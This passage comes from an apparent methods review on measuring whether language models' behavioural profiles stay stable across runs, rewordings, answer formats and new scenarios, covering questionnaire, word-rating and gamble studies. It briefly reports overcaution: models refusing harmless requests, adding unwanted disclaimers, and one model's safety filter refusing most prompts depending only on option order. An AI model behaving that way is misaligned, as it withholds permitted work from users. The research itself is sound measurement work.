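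The arousal prompt, for example, defined 1 as excited and 9 as calm, although people usually expect a higher number to mean more excitement. If a model sometimes read the scale backwards, it would rate "terror" as calming and "pillow" as exciting. If it made the same mistakes in each run, they would look like a stable individual view of those words. Such mistakes may have contributed to arousal's interaction, which was the second largest of the norms. Testing a second wording with the scale reversed would show whether they did.

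It's also doubtful whether rating a word counts as responding to a situation. Kriegmair and Wulff argue that a model's ratings of such a broad vocabulary show how it would evaluate virtually any situation. The comparison works statistically, since every model rates the same words and the analysis separates each model's overall level from its deviations on particular words. But a word in a rating task comes with no user, request or choice of action, so a model's rating of "funeral" doesn't show whether it will correct a grieving user's mistake.

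Each word is also a single prompt rather than a class of situations. Studying classes would require grouping the words, for example into threats and comforts, and checking whether a model's deviations were similar within each group. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations persist when the words appear in context and whether they predict other behaviour.

### Repeated questionnaires

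Several groups have repeated whole questionnaires. Shao and colleagues gave nine models seven questionnaires five times in each of two languages, sending each of the 157 items in a separate conversation. Whether the questions were in Chinese or English, most models answered much the same way in each run. The two GPT-5.4 models were among the most reliable, and Kimi-K2 was less so. The researchers left the temperature at each provider's default, so some of the differences between models may be due to temperature.

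Their main measure was an intraclass correlation, calculated separately for each model and language. It estimates what share of the variation between a model's answers to different items would recur in another run. But most models agree with items about kindness and reject items about enjoying cruelty, which raises the coefficient for all of them. A model without a distinctive profile could therefore score close to 1. The calculation also used only items the model answered in all five runs, which left out those it sometimes declined to answer.

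The rule for declined items hides further variation. The models were instructed to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. If a model answered "N/A", refused, or gave an unusable reply, the program sent the item again, for up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid answer. If a model declines an item 60% of the time, it would decline all five attempts in about 8% of runs (0.6⁵), so about 92% of runs would contain a number for an item that the model usually declines.

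Even after these retries, 13.3% of items remained unanswered, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Kriegmair and Wulff also retried failed ratings, sometimes changing the prompt or raising the temperature. A study of stability should keep the first reply to every prompt and count refusals as results.

Contreras used more runs and more models. He wrote 300 items about behaviours typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation at a temperature of 1. He derived five scales from the answers, including guardedness and verbosity. The models' scores on these scales correlated across runs at 0.965 or higher.

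Each of these scores is an average over 10 to 29 items, so much of the noise in single answers cancels out. The high correlations therefore apply to a model's overall level on each scale, and its pattern of answers within a scale may recur less consistently.

The scores were also poor predictors of how the models behaved. When 151 people rated samples of the models' open-ended replies, their ratings correlated with the models' own scores at only 0.09 on average. For guardedness the correlation was −0.14, although people and judge models largely agreed on which models were cautious. Repeating the questionnaire more often would not raise these correlations much, because the scores were already almost free of noise.

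Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models complete the survey 20 times in the role of each of the same 30 employees. The intraclass correlation varied across models, from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and several others, with a median of 0.87. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five runs would raise the lowest value to about 0.84. These figures measure how consistently a model's answers distinguish between the employees, so they are not evidence about the model's own profile.

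### Run-to-run noise as a baseline

Repeated runs also provide a baseline for judging other changes. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's data, the average answer to an item differed by 0.05 points between two runs of the same survey. When they switched the survey from Lithuanian to English, it differed by 0.26 points, about five times the difference expected from chance.

Shao and colleagues' results also differed by language, so a profile that repeats almost perfectly in one language can look quite different in another. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on authority, loyalty and purity, and lower on fairness and agreeableness, but the size of the shifts varied from model to model. Kimi-K2 left 34.1% of items unanswered in English and only 6.5% in Chinese.

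Chance variation between runs, as well as the two-month gap, makes their comparison of two prompt wordings hard to interpret. The wordings were nearly identical, with one asking the model to "decide" how accurately a statement described it and the other asking it to "indicate" this. For each model, the researchers averaged the absolute differences between a run with one wording and a run with the other. Such an average would be greater than zero by chance even if the wording had no effect. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini showed relatively small differences between wordings, but they were also among the models that varied least between runs of the same wording. Some of the other models' apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore be noise.

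If the researchers had repeated the first wording in June, along with the second, they would have had a baseline for both problems, because any difference between the first wording's April and June results could come only from chance or from changes to the models.

### Recognising a model is not measuring its profile

Shao and colleagues' classifiers matched a new run to the right model about 84% of the time, and up to 78% of the time when trained on one language and tested on the other. This is strong evidence that something about each model recurs across runs. But a classifier can use any difference between models, so its success doesn't show that their profiles are reliable.

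One model might correct 40% of false claims in each of five situation classes, and another 60%. With 100 replies per class, each model's overall rate has a standard error of about 0.02, so a classifier that splits them at 50% would almost never make a mistake. Yet neither model has a distinctive profile. If a researcher subtracted each model's overall rate from its class rates and correlated what was left between two sets of runs, she would expect a correlation of about zero.

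Refusals can also identify a model. Shao and colleagues' classifiers were still 67% to 78% accurate when given only a record of which items each model had left unanswered. They were 81% to 83% accurate with the answers alone, and adding the record improved this very little. Style can identify a model as well. Kriegmair and Wulff cite a classifier that recognised the source of a text 97% of the time, mostly from characteristic phrases and formatting.

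A classifier can also have low accuracy when the profiles are very reliable, because it will often confuse closely related models whose profiles are nearly the same. Adding a near copy of one model to the study would lower the accuracy without changing how well any profile repeats.

Shao and colleagues have published their raw answers, so other researchers could run a more direct test on the same nine models. They would compute each model's distinctive profile in each run, correlate these profiles between runs, and analyse the unanswered items separately.

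## Does the profile survive rewording and changes of answer format?

A profile that recurs when a researcher repeats the same prompts may still depend on how she phrased them. To test this, she rewords each scenario and checks whether the same model gives the same pattern of rates. She can also change the answer format, such as by swapping the order of two options or reversing a rating scale. Either test works only if the new version describes the same situation as the old one.

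### Rewording a scenario without changing the situation

Before rewording a prompt, the researcher should list what has to stay the same: the feature that defines the situation class, every fact relevant to the answer, the request, and any options offered. Vocabulary, sentence order and length can vary. When rewording messages from distressed users, it is hard to keep the strength of the feeling constant. "I'm devastated" and "I'm a bit down" both express distress, but they may call for different responses. Readers who don't know which version is the original can rate the distress in each, and the researcher can drop pairs with very different ratings.

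A researcher should judge whether each rewording keeps the original meaning before she sees how the tested models respond. Otherwise she may be tempted to assume that any rewording that changed a model's answer also changed the meaning. Suppose 20 of 100 rewordings change what a model does. If she discards ten of those 20 for this reason, only ten of the remaining 90 show a change, and the apparent instability falls from 20% to about 11%.

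*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that avoids this problem. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which a person or animal is in little danger while a nearby object faces serious damage. In one, a dog is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in beside it. The model has to say which it would deal with first, and the researchers count how often it chooses the person or animal. They produced the prompts from 34 basic scenes by substituting different animals or people.

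Changing a small detail in these scenes can change who or what is in danger. In one scene, a cat deliberately jumps from a table towards a thick carpet just as a porcelain cup slips towards a tiled floor. In a control version, the cat loses its footing on a high balcony and the cup falls towards a padded box, so the cat is the one in danger. In ten control prompts of this kind, every model chose the endangered person or animal at least 85% of the time. A careless paraphrase that changed "jumps" to "falls" would make the first scene more like the control.

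Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote one new version of each prompt. Its instructions were to keep the subject, the object, the setting, their physical condition, all numbers and both options in their original order. It could not add hazards, conclusions about risk, moral rules or a third option. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each new version with the original, without seeing each other's verdicts. They checked four things:

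- whether the meaning was the same;
- whether the constraints of the task were intact;
- whether the English was natural;
- whether the wording had changed substantially.

The last check matters because a "paraphrase" that only moves a comma would pass the other three and make any model look stable. Li and colleagues excluded a prompt if either judge rejected it on any point or gave an invalid verdict. They did not repair rejected versions or use the tested models' answers to choose between them. The remaining 262 prompts still covered all 34 scenes. The researchers also read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning.

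They sent each accepted paraphrase to four models, four times each, and compared the replies with those to the originals.

| Model | Chose the person or animal, original | Paraphrase | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to 0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | 2.1 (−4.8 to 9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to 3.8) |
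| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to 9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, so the study did not detect an effect of rewording, but it doesn't rule one out. If a developer can tolerate a change of up to 10 points, the first three models pass, because their whole intervals lie within that limit. With a limit of 5 points, no model passes. The rate for Jev, a model that picks between fixed options instead of writing text, could have fallen by as much as 22 points. Jev answered more than 1,000 times in each condition, but its interval is still wide because replies to variants of one scene tend to be alike and the researchers treated only the 34 scenes as independent.

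The comparison has other weaknesses. GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge of the paraphrases and one of the tested models, so it may have approved paraphrases that it interpreted the same way as the originals. Different models also labelled the free-text replies to the originals and those to the paraphrases, so a difference between the labellers could hide a real change or create a false one.

The test's main limitation for our purposes is that it compares overall rates. If the paraphrases made a model protect dogs in water more often and dogs in the rain less often, the two changes could cancel out. ProtectionBench groups its scenes into seven settings, such as shallow water, rain and routine washing, and its data are public, so a researcher could compute each model's profile across the settings for both versions and check whether the pattern recurs.

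### Three ways a rewording can change a profile

A rewording can move a model's whole profile up or down, change the shape of every model's profile in the same way, or change the shape of only one model's profile. The table illustrates these outcomes with the invented Model A, whose rates were 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. In this example, the researcher also sends the new wording to Models B and C.

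| Effect of the rewording | Model A's new rates | Correlation with old raw profile | Correlation with old distinctive profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers all of Model A's rates by 0.10 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raises all three models' rates under distress by 0.20 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Swaps Model A's rates for experts and distressed users | 0.90, 0.50, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.80 | −1.00 |

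In the second row, the new wording may simply have made the distress sound milder. Model A still differs from the other models in the same way, so its signature has survived. In the third row, the signature has reversed. The raw correlations of 0.92 and 0.80 both look high, and the researcher needs the other models' replies to the new wording to tell whether a change in shape is specific to Model A.

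AlienBench provides a real example of a change in level. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen wrote five new versions of their basic request for a description of an alien creature. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 out of 10 with the original wording and 7.97 with a version that asked what the creature looks like and how it lives. The average over all ten models rose by less than half a point with the same version, so most of the increase was specific to Mistral Large 4. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the model's 2.81-point increase, which would have a standard error of about 0.8 if scores varied as much between replies with the new wording as with the original.

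The models' rankings were more stable than their scores. Across all pairs of wordings, the median rank correlation was 0.75, with a range of 0.58 to 0.97. But a typical model's score differed by 1.21 points between two wordings, so scores from different wordings are not comparable.

Two of the new versions replaced "alien planet" with "a planet other than Earth", and all ten models scored higher on both. The phrases mean the same thing, but mentioning Earth may have encouraged the models to make their creatures less like Earth animals. Other words changed too, so we can't be sure this was the reason. The researchers do not report an independent check that their versions were equivalent.

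Only one of the six prompts was reworded, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's profile across all six would recur. The results do suggest that rewording a prompt could change every model's profile in the same direction. One of the two versions that mention Earth raised the average score by 2.4 points. If a researcher replaced the basic request with this version and kept the other five prompts, that entry would rise in every model's profile. The increase ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 points across models, so some of the models' distinctive profiles would change as well.

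*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of option order limited to one model, Claude Opus 5.5. The paper tests models on choices between a gamble and a sure outcome in many situations. In one task, an AI system had to choose how many decisions it could make without human review. Claude refused to answer 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% when it described the sure option first. When the choice was about abstract tokens for the model itself, Claude refused every time in either order. Its refusal profile would therefore look almost identical across the two situations with the gamble first, and completely different with the sure option first.

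Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never refused when given the same prompts, so the effect was not common to Anthropic's recent models. But the refusals came from a safety filter and included no explanation, so the order of the options may have affected the software around Opus 5.5 rather than the model itself.

### Answering the scale instead of the question

The order of the answer options can affect a profile. More generally, a model may have a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, one label or one position regardless of the item's content. A model that tends to choose high numbers will seem anxious if high numbers stand for anxiety, and calm if they stand for calmness. The bias recurs in every run, so repeating the prompts doesn't reveal it.

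In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from such biases. They tested 56 models (46 open-weight and ten proprietary) on 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five were the scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire, and the other 24 were questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk. They compared the results with existing data from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

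The test relies on items that point in opposite directions. On a scale for neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, because agreeing indicates more of the trait. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing indicates less. Meyer and colleagues describe the answer of model i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ_i is the model's level of the trait. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b_i is positive if the model tends to give high answers and negative if it tends to give low ones, and ε_ij is noise.

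Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5, so the midpoint m is 3. A model with a trait level of 4 and no bias would answer 4 to forward-keyed items and 2 to reverse-keyed ones. A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 would answer 4 to both. The two models' scores would differ only if the questionnaire included reverse-keyed items.

Averaged over many items, a model's forward-keyed answers come to F = θ + b and its reverse-keyed answers to R = 2m − θ + b. A researcher can therefore estimate both quantities for each model:

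θ = m + (F − R)/2,

b = (F + R)/2 − m.

She can also compare F and R across models. If the models differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, so the correlation between F and R will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages will rise and fall together and the correlation will be positive. When trait and bias are independent and noise is negligible, the correlation is

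ρ = (σ²_b − σ²_θ) / (σ²_b + σ²_θ),

where σ²_b and σ²_θ are the variances of bias and trait across models. The share of their sum due to bias is then (1 + ρ)/2.

The personality questionnaire gave these correlations.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

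By this measure, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. When the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items were excluded, the correlations were still 0.55 to 0.74, or a bias share of about 78–87%. The result also hardly changed when the researchers left out reverse-keyed items with negations, so trouble understanding words such as "not" doesn't explain it either.

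These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 81–90% of any one model's answers are due to bias. The models' estimated trait levels were all fairly close to the midpoint. When models hardly differ in a trait, even a moderate bias will account for most of the variation between them.

The sample also included many small models. The open-weight models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Within this range, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones but more biased than the average person.

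### Why a biased questionnaire looks reliable

Researchers often treat high agreement between items as evidence that a scale measures one trait. Before calculating it, they reverse the answers to reverse-keyed items, so that a high number always means more of the trait. A model's bias then adds b to its scores on forward-keyed items and subtracts b from those on reverse-keyed ones. If a share p of the items in a long questionnaire is reverse-keyed, the average covariance between two items is approximately

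σ²_θ + (1 − 2p)²σ²_b.

The full variance of the bias counts as agreement when no items are reverse-keyed, a quarter of it when a quarter are, and none when half are.

The results of Meyer and colleagues follow this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average agreement between items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. The models' correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 when the researchers repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions. When all or nearly all items pointed the same way, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which would normally pass for good evidence of a trait. With balanced keying, the average was near zero.

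The items in a test can determine a model's apparent profile, so a researcher could make a model appear more or less cautious just by choosing different items. Meyer and colleagues computed each model's profile twice, once from forward-keyed items and once from reverse-keyed ones. The gap between the two profiles was small for the average person and larger for every model. It was about twice as large for open-weight models as for proprietary ones, and larger for risk than for personality.

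Gambling tasks had the same problem. If option B is always the risky one, a model that prefers the label B will look like a risk-taker. In one task, however, the label given to the risky option depended on whether the gambles involved gains or losses. A model that answered differently in that task may have been responding to the gains and losses, which is the kind of pattern a situation profile is meant to record.

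Meyer and colleagues list several limitations. They treated each model as one respondent in its default state, tested only models that had been through post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and covered only personality and risk. Their equation leaves out other habits, such as favouring the middle or the extremes of a scale. A sample of 56 is small for studying individual differences, and ten proprietary models are too few for standard statistical tests. Some items, such as "I like to go to parties", may not make sense for a language model. For this reason, they do not conclude that models lack stable dispositions.

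They also used a temperature of zero. They doubt that sampling would change such large effects, but they did not test this. At temperature zero, a small preference can become an all-or-nothing answer, so some of the biases may be weaker in sampled replies.

### What response bias does to a situation profile

If every situation class uses the same answer format, a constant bias raises or lowers the whole profile, and double centring removes it. If the format differs between classes, the bias changes the profile's shape. Suppose a model would correct 60% of false claims in both casual chat and distress, but a yes-or-no format makes it say "yes" 15 percentage points too often. If "yes" means correcting the claim in the casual prompts and letting it stand in the distress prompts, the measured rates will be 75% and 45%. The model will seem much less likely to correct distressed users, and the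 gap will recur in new scenarios that use the same format.

To prevent this, she can make each answer mean "correct the claim" in half of the prompts within every class, and vary the order of the options in the same way. The two errors then cancel in the average. Meyer and colleagues similarly suggest reversing the rating scale for half of the items in a questionnaire. They haven't tested this, but they found that reversing the scale for all items doesn't solve the problem. Free-text replies avoid the fixed options, but the judge model that labels them may have its own bias.

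These findings are compatible with the stable differences that Kriegmair and Wulff found in word ratings. Meyer and colleagues compared models' overall scores on each trait, which a bias towards high or low answers directly affects, whereas the interaction in the word study excludes each model's overall level. A model can rate every word too high and still rate "funeral" unusually relative to other words in every run. Both effects could still depend on the prompt, since most of the word scales had only one wording.

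### Choices between a gamble and a sure amount

Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse. In their terms, a model is stable if irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect its choices, and consistent if it makes similar choices in different situations. A consistent model has a nearly flat situation profile. A model can also be stable without being consistent, if its choices differ between situations in the same way each time.

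To measure stability, the researchers had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. Each model faced each of the 11 sure amounts 50 times. From these choices, the researchers estimated the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it would choose as often as the gamble. The gamble's expected value, or average payoff, is 10 tokens, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 means that the model avoids risk.

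They then varied the answer format, the order of the options, and whether the model saw the 11 sure amounts together or separately. They also reworded the prompt in 37 ways without changing its information, for example by replacing "50%" with "5 in 10 times". Another 31 versions added a sentence that should not matter, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. These additions test stability less clearly, since a model could reasonably be more careful if it expects a review.

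The table shows how much each model's certainty equivalent varied, in tokens. The first column gives the standard deviation over repeated runs. The other columns give the largest difference between versions, but for the rewritten prompts the researchers counted only the 80% of versions that varied least.

| Model | Repeated runs | Rewritten prompt | Option order | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
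| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but these figures show it was the least stable. The zeros are partly due to the coarse steps between sure amounts. A model that always takes the gamble over 9 tokens and always takes 10 tokens over the gamble gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. If a rewording moved its true switching point from 9.1 to 9.9, its choices would stay the same and the test would not detect the change.

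The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. The resulting certainty equivalents form small situation profiles.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first three models were all most cautious on behalf of a human, so part of the pattern is common to them. But Opus 5 was more cautious with its own tokens than with another AI system's, while Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick were more cautious with the other system's. This difference looks distinctive, but the main stability test used only one gamble and did not vary the recipient, so it doesn't show whether the difference would survive rewording.

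### Are newer models stable because they calculate?

Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models tended to be more stable and closer to risk-neutral. For example, the certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They suggest that both trends arise because newer models increasingly choose whichever option has the higher expected value, which stays the same however the question is phrased.

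Some of their evidence supports this. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. Models were also less stable in some realistic scenarios where they avoided risk. In three of these scenarios, where a bad outcome only meant less of something, such as revenue, changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the range between the gamble's two outcomes.

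But in three other cases, models avoided risk just as strongly and were still very stable. Changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the range. In these scenarios, a bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. The researchers attribute the stability to the models following a simple rule against crossing the threshold. Three cases of each kind are not many, but they suggest that any clear rule can make a model's choices stable, whether or not the rule maximises expected value.

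Older models could also do the calculation. The researchers examined 13,538 replies in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and that value was rarely wrong. Details of the scenario more often outweighed it in the older models' replies. Even among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its choice.

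Newer models don't always follow expected value either. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble's expected value was $10, but valued the gamble about 8% below its expected value when that was $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash's valuation went from about 5% below expected value to about 15% below over the same range. Opus 5 often worked out the expected value and then chose the safer option because of a duty to pensioners or the importance of human oversight.

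The evidence therefore better fits the broader explanation that models are stable when they apply one rule and ignore other details. A researcher could test this by telling the same model to maximise expected value in one condition, to follow another fixed rule, such as taking any sure amount above 7 tokens, in a second, and to use its own judgement in a third. If the model were equally stable in the first two conditions and less stable in the third, having a rule would matter more than which rule it was.

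Such a rule is easy to apply to a gamble with stated odds and payoffs. Whether to correct a distressed user usually depends on several considerations, so a model that is perfectly stable about tokens may still respond differently when someone rewords the user's message.

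## Does the profile carry over to new scenarios and contexts?

Rerunning and rewording a set of prompts shows how a model handles those particular scenarios. To claim that the model has a disposition, a researcher also has to know how it handles new ones. If Model A is disposed to correct distressed users less often than it corrects self-described experts, it should do so again with a new distressed user who is wrong about something else.

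### Two scenario sets from one definition

The most direct test uses two sets of scenarios for the same situation classes. The researcher defines each class in writing, for example "the user describes a recent loss and makes a false factual claim". She also lists the features that should not differ between classes or sets, such as topic, obviousness of the error, potential harm and message length. Two people then each write one set from these instructions without seeing each other's work. She gives both sets to the same models, computes each model's distinctive profile in each set, and correlates the two profiles.

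To see what correlation to expect, add one more term to the earlier description of a score. Besides its true distinctive value in a class, with variance σ²_c, each model also has a peculiar response to each individual scenario, with variance σ²_d. With S scenarios per class and n runs of each, the expected correlation between the two distinctive profiles, taken over all the models, is

σ²_c / (σ²_c + σ²_d/S + σ²_e/(Sn)).

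Suppose σ²_c is 0.010, σ²_d is 0.040 and the error variance σ²_e is 0.25, with eight scenarios per class and 25 runs of each. The two sets should correlate at about 0.62. If the researcher had only repeated the first set, the responses peculiar to individual scenarios would have recurred too, and the correlation would have been about 0.92. Even with unlimited runs of each scenario, the correlation between the two sets would be only 0.67, because eight scenarios are a small sample of the class.

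### When the sets don't match

The two sets can also give different results because one is harder. If the second set's errors are more obscure for every model, all the rates fall together, and the separate normative profiles account for the change. Added difficulty is a problem when it affects only some models.

Suppose the expert scenarios in the second set contain false claims that Models B and C recognise as false but Model A doesn't. Model A's rate for claimed expertise falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and nothing else changes. Its distinctive profile was (0, 0.10, −0.10, 0) in the first set and is now (0.05, −0.05, −0.05, 0.05), so the correlation between the two is zero. The researcher might conclude that Model A has no stable response to experts, although it may treat experts just as before and not know that these claims are wrong.

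She can guard against this by asking every model about each claim in a neutral prompt, with no expert and no distress, and keeping only the claims that all the models reliably call false. Her conclusions then apply only to errors the models can recognise.

She can also check the match afterwards by pooling the scenarios and repeatedly splitting each class into random halves. If the random halves agree much better than the two original sets did, the sets differ systematically. For example, one writer's distressed users may have been grieving while the other's were angry.

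### When the sets match too well

The opposite mistake is to write the second set of scenarios by changing names and details in the first. Each new scenario then produces nearly the same scenario-specific response as its original. If those responses correlate at 0.9 between the sets, the two profiles will also correlate at about 0.9 given enough runs, even if the models have no class-level signature (σ²_c = 0).

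A researcher who asks one language model to generate a hundred distress scenarios may get the same few plots repeatedly, and a random split will then put versions of each plot in both halves. To split Li and colleagues' prompts into two sets, a researcher would have to keep all versions of each of the 34 basic scenes in the same set.

The second set should share the defining feature of each class with the first and as little else as possible. A reader can compare pairs of scenarios, one from each set, and flag those with the same plot. The researcher should replace one scenario in each flagged pair before sending any to the models.

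Published studies have varied the scenarios or their context in other ways. Most measured trait or value profiles, so they provide only partial evidence on whether a situation profile carries over.

### The same questionnaire after different conversations

In an early study, *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 language models from six families the same 40-item questionnaire after different conversations. The questionnaire covered ten basic values, including benevolence, tradition and power. Before answering, each model had a short conversation with a second copy of itself, which had instructions to play a human user. The opening message set the topic: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. For each conversation, they asked every item separately, so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

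They ranked each model's ten values after each conversation, correlated the rankings for every pair of topics, and averaged the correlations. They repeated the procedure 50 times with the answer options in different orders.

| Model | Mean correlation between topics |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.84 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.73 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (version 0.2) | 0.48 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 0.47 |
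| Phi-2 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.17 |

Every model with instruction or chat training was more stable than its base version. These models are all old, but their range of stability is still informative, since a chat about chess is no reason for a model's values to change.

The study measured value profiles with the same 40 items each time. It therefore tests whether an irrelevant conversation changes the answers to fixed questions, but not whether a pattern across situations recurs in new situations.

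The correlations also include any order of values that the models share, and they probably do share one. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave the same questionnaire to a later group of models. Averaged over the 14 models with usable answers, self-direction, universalism and benevolence ranked highest, and power ranked last by a wide margin. A model that had learned only this shared order would repeat it after every conversation.

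How much of the 0.84 could the common order explain? In principle, all of it. To find out, we would need the correlation between different models' value orders after different conversations, the equivalent of Wright and Jackson's random strangers. Call it b, and call the correlation within one model w. If the models follow the common order equally strongly and are equally noisy, removing that order leaves a correlation of roughly

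(w − b) / (1 − b).

With w at 0.84, a b of 0.40 would leave 0.73, meaning most of the stability would be specific to Mixtral. A b of 0.80 would leave 0.20. Kovač and colleagues published their code, so a researcher could repeat the experiment and calculate b.

The common order doesn't explain why some models scored much lower than others. But those models may follow that order less closely or answer more randomly, so the table doesn't rank the models' signatures.

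A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to removing the effect of a shared order of values. Kovač and colleagues told each model to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books, one at a time, and ranked the characters on each value separately. If every character rates benevolence highly, their ranking on benevolence is unaffected, so a shared order of values can't raise the correlation. The highest correlation was 0.43, again from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and 0.50 when the models played 50 real people. The drop from 0.84 suggests that the shared order raised the earlier result, but it doesn't show by how much, because the models weren't playing characters in that experiment. The ranking on each value also still reflects differences in how readily each character agrees with everything.

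### Imagined places and life events

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed the context in ways that might reasonably matter. They told each model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar, a vehicle or a workplace, or that it had just been through one of six life events, such as divorce or losing a job. Before and after each change, the model completed a personality questionnaire that scored five traits out of 60 each. The study covered four models and two agent frameworks (software that lets a model plan and act in several steps) and collected 39,240 trait records.

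Gemini 2.0 Flash gained up to 10 points on openness or extraversion in some places. Where GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness fell, it typically fell by about 2 points, but inside the AutoGen framework, which also ran on GPT-4o-mini, it fell by nearly 20 points in several places. A researcher comparing two scenario sets therefore has to keep the surrounding software the same, or the effect of a software change may look like a failure of the profile to carry over.

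A model's extraversion scores in the six places form a small situation profile, although the questionnaire measures traits and the paper reports average shifts instead of correlations between profiles. To test whether this profile carries over, a researcher would need a second, separately written set of bars, vehicles and workplaces. The scores would still come from self-descriptions, and the models were prompted to take their surroundings into account, so a shift may only mean that they followed this instruction.

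Measuring each shift from the model's own starting point removes the model's elevation but leaves any pattern the models share, and that pattern seems to be very strong. The paper reports an average coefficient of change for each model in each place. Across the six places, the coefficients for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b correlate at more than 0.99. All three models changed least in the bar and most in the vehicle. Because the models come from three different developers, such close agreement suggests that the pattern comes from the descriptions of the places or from how the researchers calculated the coefficients, not from any one model. Someone who looked only at Claude's coefficients might have mistaken the shared pattern for Claude's own signature.

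### The same facets in different kinds of task

Liu and colleagues' study of 20 facets of character comes closer to using separate scenario sets. Within each register, such as everyday advice or carrying out a task, the two halves that correlated at 0.933 had no scenarios in common, and each half had 20 scenarios per facet. This is evidence that the profiles carry over to new scenarios of the same kind. But both halves came from the same writing process, so some scenarios in one half may closely resemble scenarios in the other.

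Noise explains little of the drop to an average correlation of 0.76 between registers. Liu and colleagues estimate the reliability of a full profile at 0.963, and correcting for unreliability raises the 0.76 only to about 0.79. The size of the drop depended on which registers they compared. The two advice registers correlated at 0.89 on average, while first-person decisions and tasks correlated at only 0.63. How a model responds when asked about its own choices is therefore a relatively poor guide to how it carries out tasks.

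These are trait profiles, and the correlations include whatever pattern the models share, which could raise or lower them. A preference common to every model, such as for the organised option over the risky one, raises all the correlations. If every model becomes more cautious when it gives advice, the correlations between registers fall, although the models may still differ from one another in the same ways. A researcher could settle this with Liu and colleagues' data. For each facet, she could compute every model's rates in the four registers from one half of the scenarios, remove the model's average and the pattern common to all the models, and check whether the remainder recurs in the other half. This would properly test for a distinctive situation profile, though with only four points per facet she would have to pool the results over models and facets.

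### Traits that survive a change of task

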